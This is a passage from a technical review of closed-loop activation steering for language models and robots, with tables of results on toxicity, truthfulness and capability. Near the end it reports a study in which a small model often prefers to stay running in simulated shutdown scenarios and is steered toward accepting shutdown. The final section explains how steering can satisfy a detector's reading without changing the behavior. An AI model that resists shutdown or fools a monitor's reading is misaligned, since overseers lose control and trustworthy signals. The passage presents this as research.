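| Gemma 2 2B, unsteered | 4.17 | 13.42 | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1 |
| Sequential Mean-AcT | 0.68 | 3.23 | 14.92 | 6.97 | 51.8 |
| With PID | 0.51 | 2.90 | 15.22 | 7.02 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, unsteered | 5.80 | 15.00 | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3 |
| Sequential Mean-AcT | 1.21 | 5.09 | 9.83 | 5.71 | 64.2 |
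| With PID | 0.72 | 4.36 | 9.56 | 6.08 | 64.5 |

PID Steering reduced toxicity about eightfold on both models, as measured by the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues also give this figure for the model judge, but the judge's scores show 4.6-fold and 3.4-fold reductions. Capability fell slightly, by 1.8 MMLU points on Gemma and 0.8 on Llama.

Most of the reduction came from sequential Mean-AcT. On Gemma, the integral and derivative terms removed a further 0.17 percentage points, or about two completions in a thousand, and the margins of the two methods overlap. On Llama, they removed a further 0.49 points, but the two methods' margins were 0.41 and 0.49 points.

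The extra gain might come from a stronger edit rather than better error correction, because the integral term strengthens the edit by moving the average activation past the target. Running sequential Mean-AcT at a slightly higher strength would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Whether PID Steering is closed-loop

Nguyen and colleagues describe PID Steering as a "closed-loop design" in their abstract. Skifstad, Yang and Chou dispute this in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, which presents A-LQR. They object that PID Steering computes its control signals offline.

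In the toxicity experiments, the control is open-loop while the model answers. Changing the edit at layer 10 changes the activation at layer 11, but not the edit at layer 11, which is a stored vector.

The sequential version of PID Steering does have feedback during calibration, when the developer computes the vectors. Changing the edit at layer 10 changes the average error at layer 11 and therefore the vector computed there. The method thus runs a feedback controller once, on an average over many prompts, and later applies the same edits to individual prompts. The non-sequential version lacks feedback even in calibration because it measures its differences without any steering. Ordinary activation addition, which Nguyen and colleagues claim is a proportional controller, lacks feedback for the same reason. It has the controller's formula, but the error in the formula comes from an unsteered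 model.

Replaying an average correction can cancel only the average error. In the example with errors of 1 and 3, the proportional edit is 2, which brings the average error to zero but leaves the first prompt 1 past the target and the second 1 short of it. These remaining errors don't appear in the stability analysis because it tracks only the average.

PID Steering can also supply the direction for directional ablation at every layer. This ablation is closed-loop by itself, and the PID terms still contribute only a stored direction.

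Another group's implementation, the layer-wise PID baseline in *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026), removes even the size of the error. It scales each difference vector to length one before applying the formula, with gains of 1, 0.05 and 0.02, so the vectors do not shrink as steering takes effect. If they all pointed the same way, the integral sum would make the edit grow steadily with depth, reaching twice its initial length after 20 layers. The baseline is a schedule of strengths by layer, so a poor result for it would be little evidence about feedback.

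### A-LQR's setpoint

A-LQR needs a quantity that it can read on any single prompt, without a desired partner to compare it with. Skifstad and colleagues take the difference-in-means vector at each layer, call its length $\mu_k$, and scale it to a unit vector $v_k$. The score is $v_k \cdot z_k$, where $z_k$ is the activation of the last token, and the setpoint is

$$\beta_k^* = \lambda\, \mu_k.$$

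The developer chooses one number, $\lambda$, for the whole model. Multiplying it by $\mu_k$ adapts the target to layers whose activations differ in size.

In the formality example, the difference vector has length 5, so $\lambda = 1$ puts the setpoint at 5, between the casual average of 2.8 and the formal average of 7.8. Reaching the formal average takes $\lambda = 1.56$. Unlike the half-space corrections, A-LQR also lowers any score above its setpoint, so at $\lambda = 1$ it would make a typical formal activation less formal.

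Two concepts steered with the same $\lambda$ may not appear equally often in the output. In one test, Skifstad and colleagues steered stories toward football and church at the same time by tracking two setpoints. At $\lambda = 1$, 61 percent of the stories involved football and 18 percent involved church. At $\lambda = 2.5$, the shares were 90 and 62 percent.

### Planning the edits backward from the last layer

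The name A-LQR comes from the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method for choosing the gains of a feedback controller. Let $\delta_k$ be the deviation from the desired activation at layer $k$. Near a reference path through the layers, the model behaves approximately as

$$\delta_{k+1} = A_k \delta_k + u_k,$$

where $A_k$ is the layer's Jacobian. Skifstad and colleagues compute it at the average activation of the desired prompts. The regulator then minimizes a cost that penalizes both deviations and edits:

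$$J = \delta_T^\top Q_T\, \delta_T + \sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\left(\delta_k^\top Q_k\, \delta_k + u_k^\top R_k\, u_k\right).$$

A larger $Q$ makes the controller push harder toward the setpoint, and a larger $R$ makes it edit less. The Jacobians let the plan account for later layers. If those layers will amplify a deviation, correcting it early avoids a larger edit later.

The solution comes from the Riccati recursion, which starts at the last layer with $S_T = Q_T$ and works backward:

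$$K_k = (S_{k+1} + R_k)^{-1} S_{k+1} A_k,$$

$$S_k = Q_k + A_k^\top\!\left[S_{k+1} - S_{k+1}(S_{k+1}+R_k)^{-1}S_{k+1}\right]\! A_k.$$

The matrix $S_k$ gives the total remaining cost of a deviation at layer $k$. Suppose activations are single numbers, every layer multiplies a deviation by 0.9, and $Q$, $R$ and $S_T$ are all 1. Counting back from the last, the gains are 0.45, 0.53 and 0.54. The gain drops near the end because a correction there affects fewer later layers. If $R$ is 10, the same three gains are 0.08, 0.13 and 0.16.

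A standard regulator would feed back the whole deviation from the reference path. A-LQR feeds back only the part along $v_k$:

$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k \cdot z_k)\, K_k v_k.$$

If $K_k$ halved every vector and $v_k$ were (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) would have a score of 2.0. With a setpoint of 5, the error would be 3, and an edit of 1.5 along $v_k$ would raise the score to 3.5. With a real $K_k$, the edit usually points in a somewhat different direction from $v_k$.

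A-LQR measures the activations at each layer after earlier layers have been edited, so it passes the test that PID Steering fails. But it is still a proportional controller, with no integral term to remove a persistent error, and its penalty on edits leaves some error by design.

The direction $K_k v_k$ in the formula also stays fixed during use. Skifstad and colleagues report that the gain matrices for Llama 3 8B take up about 2 gigabytes. For a single concept, a developer could instead store one vector per layer, which would take well under a megabyte in total.

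A-LQR also slows generation. On a consumer graphics card, Llama 3 8B generated 47.3 tokens per second without steering and 33.9 with A-LQR. A simpler online controller without gain matrices was about as slow, at 34.5, so most of the delay probably comes from reading and editing the activation at every layer.

*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) extends the same regulator beyond language models to robot models built on video generators, and looks for a separate direction at each layer and each generation step.

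### Whether one set of Jacobians fits every prompt

Computing Jacobians for every new prompt would be far too slow. A-LQR computes them once and reuses the resulting gains, which is justified only if a layer has nearly the same Jacobian on different prompts. Skifstad and colleagues call this property local linearity.

To test it, they computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared them in pairs. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the few directions that a layer amplifies most. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts that were all about clouds, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. The pattern was similar in three other models. Jacobians were more similar for prompts of the same kind, such as legal text, than for prompts of different kinds, such as computer code and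 Japanese.

Prediction errors in the middle layers are a serious problem because many steering methods, including CAST, intervene there. These errors also affect the gains for earlier layers, because a regulator computes each layer's gain using predictions through every later layer.

The score has another limitation. It compares the directions in which the layers' outputs vary, but not the inputs that produce them. Consider two layers with activations of two numbers:

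$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad X = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two layers can respond to completely different edits and still have a similarity of 1 when their strongest output directions are compared. This happens if one layer copies its first input into its first output and the other copies its second input into its first output. A score of 0.8 may therefore overstate how well one prompt's Jacobian predicts the effect of an edit on another prompt. A more direct test would apply the same small edit to many prompts and compare the predicted and actual changes.

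### The bound on tracking error

Skifstad and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the steered activations can stray from the reference path. Let $\Phi_{k,j}$ be the product of the matrices $A_i - K_i$ from layer $j$ to layer $k-1$, which describes how a deviation changes between those layers with the controller running. Then

$$\lVert\delta_k\rVert \le \lVert\Phi_{k,1}\rVert\,\lVert\delta_1\rVert + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\lVert\Phi_{k,i+1}\rVert\left(\lVert\varepsilon_i\rVert + \frac{L_i}{2}\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2\right).$$

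The first term is what remains of the initial deviation. The residual $\varepsilon_i$ appears because an average of activations isn't a path the model would follow by itself. The constant $L_i$ measures how strongly the layer curves away from its linear approximation.

Suppose the controller halves the deviation at each layer, the residual is 0.1 and $L$ is 1. If the deviation starts at 0.5, the bound is 0.475 at the next layer and 0.45 at the one after, and it gradually approaches 0.28. If the deviation starts at 1, the bound grows to 1.1 and then 1.26, because the squared term and the residual together add more than the halving removes. The bound is therefore useful only for prompts that start reasonably close to the reference path.

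In ten test runs on Gemma 2 2B, the actual deviation stayed below the bound at every layer. Skifstad and colleagues estimated $L_i$ from the largest curvature they observed in sampled runs, so a new prompt could produce a larger value. On adversarial prompts and on Japanese prompts steered toward a code reference, the bound became looser but tracking stayed stable.

The bound also assumes that each edit responds to the full deviation from the reference path, as it did in the ten runs. The deployed controller differs slightly in that it responds only to the score along $v_k$, so it does not directly correct deviations in other directions.

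### Toxicity results and how the baselines were tuned

Skifstad and colleagues compared A-LQR with several methods on RealToxicityPrompts. They also built Setpoint-PID (S-PID), which applies a PID controller online to the same error as A-LQR but does not use the Jacobians. Each cell below gives the percentage of toxic completions, the perplexity of the generated text and the MMLU score.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
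|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.16 / 8.95 / 54.5 | 5.14 / 6.74 / 66.0 | 3.26 / 8.30 / 79.4 |
| Activation addition | 1.10 / 11.42 / 35.8 | 0.56 / 12.56 / 47.8 | 0.16 / 10.81 / 61.2 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.50 / 8.70 / 54.6 | 0.72 / 7.92 / 66.1 | 3.64 / 10.03 / 78.5 |
| Mean-AcT with PID | 0.86 / 8.20 / 54.0 | 0.70 / 7.59 / 66.8 | 3.52 / 8.99 / 78.5 |
| S-PID | 0.80 / 11.68 / 53.2 | 0.66 / 8.10 / 65.8 | 0.60 / 8.17 / 78.6 |
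| A-LQR | 0.18 / 12.26 / 53.6 | 0.12 / 8.35 / 67.1 | 0.12 / 9.01 / 78.5 |

A-LQR had the lowest toxicity on all three models and kept MMLU close to its unsteered level. These results work out to toxicity reductions of 23-fold, 43-fold and 27-fold, although the text describes reductions of about 30-fold to over 50-fold. The reduction was smaller on the largest models, at 17-fold on Qwen 2.5 32B and fivefold on Llama 3.1 70B.

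A-LQR also reduced toxicity on a second dataset. Using steering vectors from RealToxicityPrompts, it cut Llama 3 8B's toxicity rate from 7.18 to 0.24 percent on prompts from Jigsaw, a collection of online comments.

Fluency fell more on some small models. A-LQR raised perplexity on Gemma 2 2B from 8.95 to 12.26, while Mean-AcT cut toxicity to 0.50 percent without raising perplexity. A-LQR prevented about three more toxic completions per thousand than Mean-AcT did, but made the text substantially less fluent. On Qwen 2.5 3B, A-LQR raised perplexity from 8.96 to 22.35, and Skifstad and colleagues could not explain why that model did so much worse.

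Tuning probably accounts for part of this. The researchers tuned every method for low toxicity and varied wording, and in the main text they describe perplexity and MMLU as blind checks. In the caption to their results, however, they write that they kept perplexity within an acceptable margin of the original model's. S-PID's perplexity of 376 on Qwen 2.5 3B is hard to reconcile with that caption.

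That result also shows a weakness in the tuning target. With S-PID on Qwen, 84 percent of word pairs in the text were distinct, compared with 67 percent without steering. Gibberish is seldom toxic and can be highly varied, so it can score well on both measures used for tuning.

Activation addition's results as a baseline can depend heavily on tuning. On Llama 3 8B, Nguyen and colleagues measured 5.57 percent toxicity and no loss on MMLU, so their setting hardly steered the model. Skifstad and colleagues measured 0.56 percent toxicity, but the MMLU score fell by 18 points. Neither result fairly represents activation addition at a sensible strength.

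The same caution applies to the figure of 3.52 percent for Mean-AcT with PID on Qwen 2.5 14B, which is slightly worse than no steering, although the method worked on the other two models. An offline correction may fail on this model, or the search may have missed suitable settings. Skifstad and colleagues tested Mean-AcT with and without PID on six models, and adding PID lowered toxicity on only two, by at most 0.12 points. Their results don't reproduce the advantage that Nguyen and colleagues reported, though on the two smallest Llama and Qwen models Mean-AcT reached its low toxicity with very high perplexity.

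S-PID helps separate the value of online feedback from that of the Jacobians. On Qwen 2.5 14B, it cut toxicity to 0.60 percent, far below the offline version's level. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, the two versions had nearly equal toxicity. S-PID also uses a different setpoint, so the Qwen result does not isolate the effect of feedback. A cleaner experiment would record S-PID's average edit at each layer and replay it without taking new readings.

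S-PID steers more strongly than A-LQR at the same $\lambda$, so comparing them at equal $\lambda$ is misleading. Skifstad and colleagues tested both on highly toxic prompts. At $\lambda = 1$, S-PID reduced toxicity more than A-LQR on all six models. At $\lambda = 2$, S-PID's text became repetitive on most of the models, while A-LQR's did not.

Comparing A-LQR and S-PID at similar toxicity is fairer. On Llama 3 8B, A-LQR had lower toxicity than S-PID (1.3 against 2.7 percent) and slightly more varied wording. On Gemma 2 2B, S-PID reached 4.5 percent toxicity, and 66 percent of its word pairs were distinct. For A-LQR, that share was 63 percent at 6.9 percent toxicity and 62 percent at 2.4 percent. Planning with Jacobians therefore helps in some cases, but much of its apparent advantage comes from comparing methods at different effective strengths.

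### More truthful answers, lower MMLU scores

The main measure on TruthfulQA was the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative answers. The second number in each cell is the MMLU score.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48.6 / 51.9 | 46.2 / 64.7 | 53.2 / 78.8 | 55.3 / 82.8 |
| Activation addition | 59.0 / 35.3 | 59.1 / 46.6 | 55.9 / 61.0 | not tested |
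| ODESteer | 63.5 / 52.9 | 62.4 / 59.6 | 71.6 / 78.1 | not tested |
| S-PID | 58.3 / 50.8 | 63.0 / 64.4 | 61.5 / 75.9 | 78.5 / 79.2 |
| A-LQR | 67.8 / 48.8 | 63.6 / 65.0 | 76.3 / 71.7 | 84.7 / 75.4 |

A-LQR had the highest truthfulness score on all four models, but it lost about 7 MMLU points on both Qwen models. On the 14B model, ODESteer, which uses a curved boundary, achieved four fifths of A-LQR's gain and lost less than one MMLU point. A developer who values general knowledge would probably prefer ODESteer on that model. On Llama 3 8B, the scores of A-LQR and S-PID were too close to tell which method was better.

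The table leaves out Mean-AcT with PID because its published results appear to contain a copying error. The truthfulness scores for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B are identical to two decimal places, including the margins, so at least one set must be wrong.

The gains from every method may also be smaller on questions that weren't used to make the steering vectors. Skifstad and colleagues built the vectors from TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, which contains the same questions as the open-ended version they used for testing. The comparison between methods is still informative, since they all used the same examples.

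## Feedback from token to token

A-LQR finishes correcting the activations for a token before the model generates that token. A controller that works from token to token can also respond to how its edits change the text.

Eshraghi and colleagues built a controller of this kind, CLABS (Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering). It keeps the steering vector and strength fixed and varies only which tokens it steers.

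### Spending a budget of steered tokens

At each token, CLABS reads the activation $h_t$ at the model's 16th layer and takes its dot product with a unit vector $u$ that points toward the desired behavior. It then standardizes the result with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the same reading on calibration texts:

$$\hat{s}_t = \frac{u \cdot h_t - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

A score of 1 is thus one standard deviation above the typical reading. The tracking error is $e_t = s^* - \hat{s}_t$, where the setpoint $s^*$ was 0.75 in the experiments. CLABS also keeps a leaky average of past errors, which gives recent tokens the most weight:

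$$\bar{e}_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar{e}_{t-1} + \beta\, e_t.$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, it covers roughly the last five tokens. The two errors set a steering probability,

$$p_t = \text{clip}\big(p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar{e}_t;\; 0,\, 1\big),$$

where "clip" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. A weighted coin flip with this probability then decides whether to steer the token.

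Suppose the score is 0.25, the leaky average was 0.2 after the previous token, and $p_0$ is 0.1. The error is then 0.5 and the average becomes 0.26. With the gains used in the experiments, $\kappa_p = 1$ and $\kappa_i = 0.2$, the steering probability is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.05, or about 65 percent.

The bias $p_0$ controls the budget, the share of tokens that CLABS may steer. Eshraghi and colleagues adjusted $p_0$ on calibration prompts until the controller steered the chosen share, such as half of all tokens. The budget is an average rather than a hard limit, but on new prompts the actual share stayed within four percentage points of the target.

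CFP (Contrastive Feature Projection), the gate described earlier that steers the least aligned tokens, takes the same reading as CLABS but has no memory. It is still closed-loop, like other gates that read every token. Eshraghi and colleagues had to calibrate its threshold with steering switched on, because earlier edits change how often the gate fires later.

CLABS adds memory in the form of a leaky average of past errors. If the error stays at 0.3 for many tokens, the two gains raise the steering probability by 0.36. If the error alternates between 0.3 and −0.3, most of the leaky average cancels out and the rise at each peak is 0.31. The difference is small at these gains because the memory term has a fifth of the weight of the current error.

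CLABS reads each token before editing it, so an edit can affect later readings only by changing which word the model writes, as with the layer-5 detector described earlier. In the behavior tests, the models nearly always wrote their most probable word, so many edits probably changed nothing that CLABS could measure.

### The stability region and the remaining error

To find gains that keep the loop stable, Eshraghi and colleagues assume a linear response to steering:

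$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \phi\,\hat{s}_t + (1-\phi)\,s_0 + g\,m_t + \eta_t.$$

The persistence $\phi$ is the fraction of the score that carries over to the next token, and $s_0$ is the level at which the score settles without steering. The steering gain $g$ is the rise in the score caused by steering one token, $m_t$ is 1 for a steered token and 0 otherwise, and $\eta_t$ is random disturbance. Because the route just described is narrow, $g$ has to be an average over many edits that change no word and a few that change one.

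In this model the loop is stable if

$$0 \le \phi - g\kappa_p < 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0 \le g\kappa_i < \frac{(2-\beta)(1+\phi-g\kappa_p)}{\beta}.$$

The first condition stops the response to the current error from overshooting and reversing the error's sign. The second limits the response to past errors and is looser when the memory is longer (a smaller $\beta$).

With a persistence of 0.8, a steering gain of 0.5, $\kappa_p = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.2$, $\phi - g\kappa_p$ is 0.6, which meets the first condition. The right side of the second is 1.8 × 1.6 / 0.2 = 14.4, so $\kappa_i$ can be anything below 28.8.

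The average error settles at

$$e_{ss} = \frac{N}{1-\phi+g(\kappa_p+\kappa_i)}, \qquad N = (1-\phi)(s^*-s_0) - g\,p_0.$$

If the unsteered level is 0, the setpoint 0.75 and the bias 0.1, then $N$ is 0.1. The table shows where the loop settles.

| $\kappa_p$ | $\kappa_i$ | Remaining error | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (random steering) | 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.11 | 26% |
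| 0.4 | 5 | 0.03 | 29% |
| 0.4 | just under 28.8 | 0.007 | 30% |

The error never reaches zero because the leaky average loses a fifth of its value at every token, unlike the running sum in ordinary integral action. The correction can therefore persist only if some error remains. The leak also makes CLABS much less prone to windup. Ten tokens after a run of large errors, those errors have about 11 percent of their original weight.

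The last column shows that a higher $\kappa_i$ gets closer to the setpoint by steering more tokens, which a fixed budget doesn't allow. The average score in this model settles at $s_0 + gp/(1-\phi)$, where $p$ is the share of tokens steered, whichever tokens they are. At a budget of 20 percent, CLABS, CFP and random steering would all average 0.5. The linear model can therefore show that the loop is stable, but it predicts no advantage for CLABS at a matched budget. Any advantage has to come from something the model leaves out, and Eshraghi and colleagues attribute it to steering changing some tokens more than others.

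### When the probability hits its limits

The stability proof assumes that the steering probability stays strictly between 0 and 1. At either limit, small changes in the error no longer affect what the controller does, so the loop is effectively open until the probability moves back between the limits.

High gains make this common. In the worked example, one coin flip changes the next score by 0.5 and the leaky average by 0.1. With $\kappa_i = 20$, which is well inside the stable region, the change in the average alone would move the probability by 2, twice its range. The controller would mostly switch between steering every token and steering none.

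The gains in the experiments are lower but still high for this purpose. With $\kappa_p = 1$, an error of one standard deviation moves the probability across its whole range. If scores under steering are normally distributed and still vary by about one standard deviation, the probability can be strictly between its limits for at most about 38 percent of tokens. Calibrating the *average* probability to one half doesn't prevent this. On most tokens, CLABS would then behave like CFP with a slightly blurred threshold.

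Saturation prevents the score from diverging. The controller can steer anywhere from none to all of the tokens, so the average score in the example stays between 0 and 2.5 at any gain. Badly chosen gains would still make the score swing between those levels.

### CLABS and CFP at matched budgets

Eshraghi and colleagues tested both gates on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards less toxicity, more fear or more sadness. All the gates used the same vector and strength and steered the same share of tokens. A separate classifier then scored the text, so a gate could not do well just by raising its own reading.

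CLABS and CFP changed the text most at every budget. At very small budgets, they had two to three times the effect of steering random tokens or the tokens where the model was least certain. With about half of the tokens steered, CLABS achieved 89 to 92 percent of the emotional shift from steering all of them.

A second test measured side effects on 200 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval while the toxicity vector was active on Gemma. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the steered replies against the unsteered ones. A win rate above 50 means the judge preferred the steered replies.

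| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Win rate, GPT-5 mini | Win rate, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | | |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2 | 44.9 |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 50.1 | 52.3 |
| Half, where the model is uncertain | 28.1 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Half, chosen by CFP | 24.5 | 57.1 | 56.4 |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2 | 55.6 |

Most of the improvement in perplexity comes from steering fewer tokens. Steering a random half of them removes 11 of the 18 points that steering every token adds. Choosing the tokens with CFP removes almost 6 more, and the memory in CLABS removes another 0.6, which is well within the error margins of about 2.5 points. Every gate used the same strength, so the experiment can't show whether steering all the tokens at half that strength would have worked just as well.

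CFP matched or beat CLABS in most of the judges' comparisons. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, it had the higher win rate at all three budgets in the toxicity tests on both models. When Gemma was steered toward fear at a budget of 20 percent, CFP led by about 3 points with the same judge (51.6 to 48.7). CLABS had slightly better perplexity throughout. Eshraghi and colleagues recommend CLABS for tight budgets and CFP for larger ones because it is simpler.

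They also tested the components of CLABS separately, steering half of the tokens and again making Gemma write less toxic text. Random steering reduced the toxicity score by 0.12. Reacting only to the leaky average reduced it by 0.15, reacting only to the current error by 0.21, and using both by 0.24. The results varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between runs, so reacting to the current error clearly helps, but the benefit of adding the leaky average is modest and somewhat uncertain.

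Even that larger gain isn't necessarily due to feedback, since reading the text can help a gate even if seeing the effects of its own edits doesn't. To separate these two possible sources of the gain, one could choose the token positions from an unsteered reply to the same prompt and then steer at those positions.

### Going back over text already written

Gates of this kind can't retract a word once the model has generated it. In *Steering When Necessary*, Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) address this by deleting the faulty words. They built their method, FASB (Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking), mainly for truthfulness, where it is often impossible to tell from the question alone whether the answer will be false.

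FASB lets the model generate text without steering at first, while probes on 24 attention heads estimate, after each token, the probability that the answer has deviated from the desired behavior. If the average estimate exceeds a threshold of 0.4 to 0.5, the system discards the last ten tokens and regenerates them with steering, which then stays on. The steering strength is proportional to the estimated probability. The table gives the combined scores for truth and informativeness on TruthfulQA for Llama 2 7B Chat.

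| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 |
| Every answer steered at one strength | 76.1 |
| Decision based on the question alone | 72.6 |
| FASB without deleting tokens | 62.1 |
| FASB | 80.6 |
| FASB with one fixed strength after the trigger | 82.1 |

Without backtracking, the method did worse than no steering. Cheng, Gan and colleagues conclude that intervening after the lapse is too late. Once an answer has begun with a falsehood, steering may only make the rest inconsistent with it. Adapting the steering strength did not improve results on this measure, although it did help on multiple-choice questions.

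FASB reacts to the model's output, but the reading that triggers it comes from unsteered text. It therefore corrects the model's lapses, but it would correct its own edits only if it also checked the rewritten passage and adjusted the steering again. In that respect it resembles a latched gate that can also rewrite the last ten tokens. With backtracking, a system that streams its reply would have to hold back the latest ten tokens or let users watch them disappear.

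### Testing an edit before using it

A controller can also find out what an edit would do before committing to it. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, compute the next-token probabilities twice, once without steering and once at a high strength of 2. They keep only the most likely tokens from each and measure how far apart the two distributions are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

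$$\alpha_t = \min\!\left(\sum_i \tilde{p}_i \ln\frac{\tilde{p}_i}{\tilde{q}_i},\; 2\right),$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the unsteered distribution and $\tilde{q}$ the steered one. The result becomes the steering strength for that token.

Suppose the aim is to get output in Italian. At the first token, the unsteered model gives an English word a probability of 90 percent and an Italian word 10 percent, and steering swaps these probabilities. The divergence is 1.76, so the method steers strongly. A few words later, both versions strongly favor the same Italian word. The selection keeps only that word, so the divergence is zero and steering stops. In tests on Mistral 7B, the steering strength usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens.

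The drop depends on the text, unlike the timetables described earlier. In one of the study's examples, Scalena and colleagues steered only the first token of an answer about two types of desert. The model wrote "Due", which is Italian for "two", then continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". The steered and unsteered predictions would probably still have differed at that point, so Dynamic Activation Composition would have kept steering.

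The method has no setpoint, however. It measures how much steering would change the next token, not how far the text is from the target. If the vector has little effect in some context, the divergence is small and the method reduces the steering strength, even when the text needs more. It also needs two trial passes through the model before the pass that produces the token.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) goes further by rejecting failed edits. The model chooses between two answers about a simulated shutdown, KEEP (stay running) and STOP (accept the shutdown). If a classifier detects a shutdown scenario and the model prefers KEEP, the procedure tries five steering strengths, from 1 to 20 percent of the activation's length. It accepts the smallest one that changes the answer to STOP without moving much probability away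 from the two valid answers, and keeps the original output if none qualifies.

This is feedback in a plain sense, since each failed attempt leads to a larger one, but the loop runs over repeated attempts at one token rather than over successive tokens. Davaripour presented each scenario twice, with the answers in either order. The procedure was safe but almost useless, changing only two answers among the 84 held-out presentations in which the classifier correctly detected a shutdown and the model preferred KEEP. In both cases the model already chose STOP when the answers came in the other order.

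None of the 192 presentations of unrelated tasks changed, although the classifier had wrongly flagged 8 of the 96 tasks. This is weaker evidence of selectivity than it seems, because the procedure accepts only a change from KEEP to STOP. The unrelated tasks have neither answer, so the rule may have prevented any change. A rule like this can block bad edits, but it can't strengthen a weak steering vector.

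### Robots and music

The height of a robot's arm is easier to measure during generation than the truthfulness or toxicity of text. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, steer OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. Their method, CTRL-STEER, sets the activity of ten neurons associated with motion. In one version, a PID controller compares the arm's measured height or speed with a setpoint at every step and adjusts the neurons accordingly.

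A second version uses a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). While running, the controller takes the neurons' activity as input, not the arm's position. The measured height or speed affects it only through the reward during training. The table averages four sets of simulated tasks. The constants are fixed values for the ten neurons.

| Method | Tasks completed, height steering (%) | Tasks completed, speed steering (%) | Average speed (cm/s) |
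|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 71.4 | 71.4 | 14.2 |
| Constant of 5 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 14.4 |
| Constant of 10 | 71.3 | 57.9 | 14.1 |
| Constant of 20 | 27.4 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| PID | 71.0 | 72.5 | 14.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.9 | 76.1 | 14.2 |

Babu and colleagues emphasize that feedback preserved task success while strong constant steering destroyed it. The last column suggests that feedback preserved success because the controllers barely steered. The setpoint for speed was 30 cm/s, but with either controller the arm moved about as fast as it did without steering, and average height hardly changed. A constant of 5 also left the tasks intact.

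Both setpoints were higher than anything the unsteered arm had done, but the robot was physically capable of reaching them. Pauses for grasping lower the average speed, but a second measure that counts only movement faster than 20 cm/s hardly changed either.

Results were better on BridgeData V2, another collection of tasks. The reinforcement-learning controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s, while task success rose from 40 to 49 percent. With a constant of 20, the average speed reached 25.2 cm/s, but success fell to 15 percent. Babu and colleagues trained a separate controller for each task and rewarded it for completing the task, which may account for part of the gain in success.

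Pitch is just as easy to measure in written music, since the notation specifies it for each note. In *Closing the Loop*, Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026) steer a model that composes orchestral music, but they use the actual pitch only to evaluate the results. Their controller instead reads the 32 sparse autoencoder features with the largest weights in the steering vector.

The autoencoder keeps only the 128 largest features and sets the rest to zero, so weak steering has no effect. As the strength gradually increases, nothing changes until it crosses a threshold, and then the effect appears all at once. Integral action suits this well because the error persists while the steering has no effect, and the accumulated error raises the strength until it is just enough to take effect. With the proportional term alone, the strength averaged 0.66, which was too low. Adding the integral term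 raised the average to 1.14, and the derivative term made little further difference.

When the aim was higher notes, the controller raised the average pitch by 3.9 semitones with an average strength of 1.15. A constant strength of 3 raised it by 3.5 semitones and seemed to damage the music slightly more. The controller failed when the aim was longer notes. It lengthened them less than the constant strength did, and its damage score was 8.45, compared with 2.84 for the constant strength. A constant strength of 1, close to the controller's average, kept 91 percent of the notes in the scale, while the controller kept 85 percent, so varying the strength was itself harmful in that case.

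Feedback did make it possible to steer a piece away from its opening style and then bring it back, which a constant push cannot do. Active steering recovered 46 to 74 percent of the original character, while switching the steering off recovered 36 to 62 percent.

### Satisfying the sensor without changing the behavior

Several of these controllers steer along the direction they read. In FASB, the probe's weights also serve as the steering vector. One objection is that such a controller can bring its reading to the setpoint by adding what the sensor measures, without changing the model's behavior.

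For example, suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the averages for true and false statements differ by (2, 1). Within each group, the first number varies a lot (variance 4) and the second very little (variance 0.25). The best linear detector divides each difference by its variance, which gives (0.5, 4), so it relies mostly on the second number. A push along the detector's direction needs to add only (0.15, 1.23) to raise the reading from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. This hardly changes the first number, which accounts for most of the difference between the groups. If the later layers mainly use that number, the model will keep producing false statements even though the detector's reading matches the average for true ones.

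Real models show the same mismatch. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared directions ranging from the best detector to the difference in means, adjusting the strength so that each disturbed neutral text equally. Across three models, ten layers and two concepts (truthfulness and sentiment), the best direction for steering was either the difference in means or closer to it than the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 combinations.

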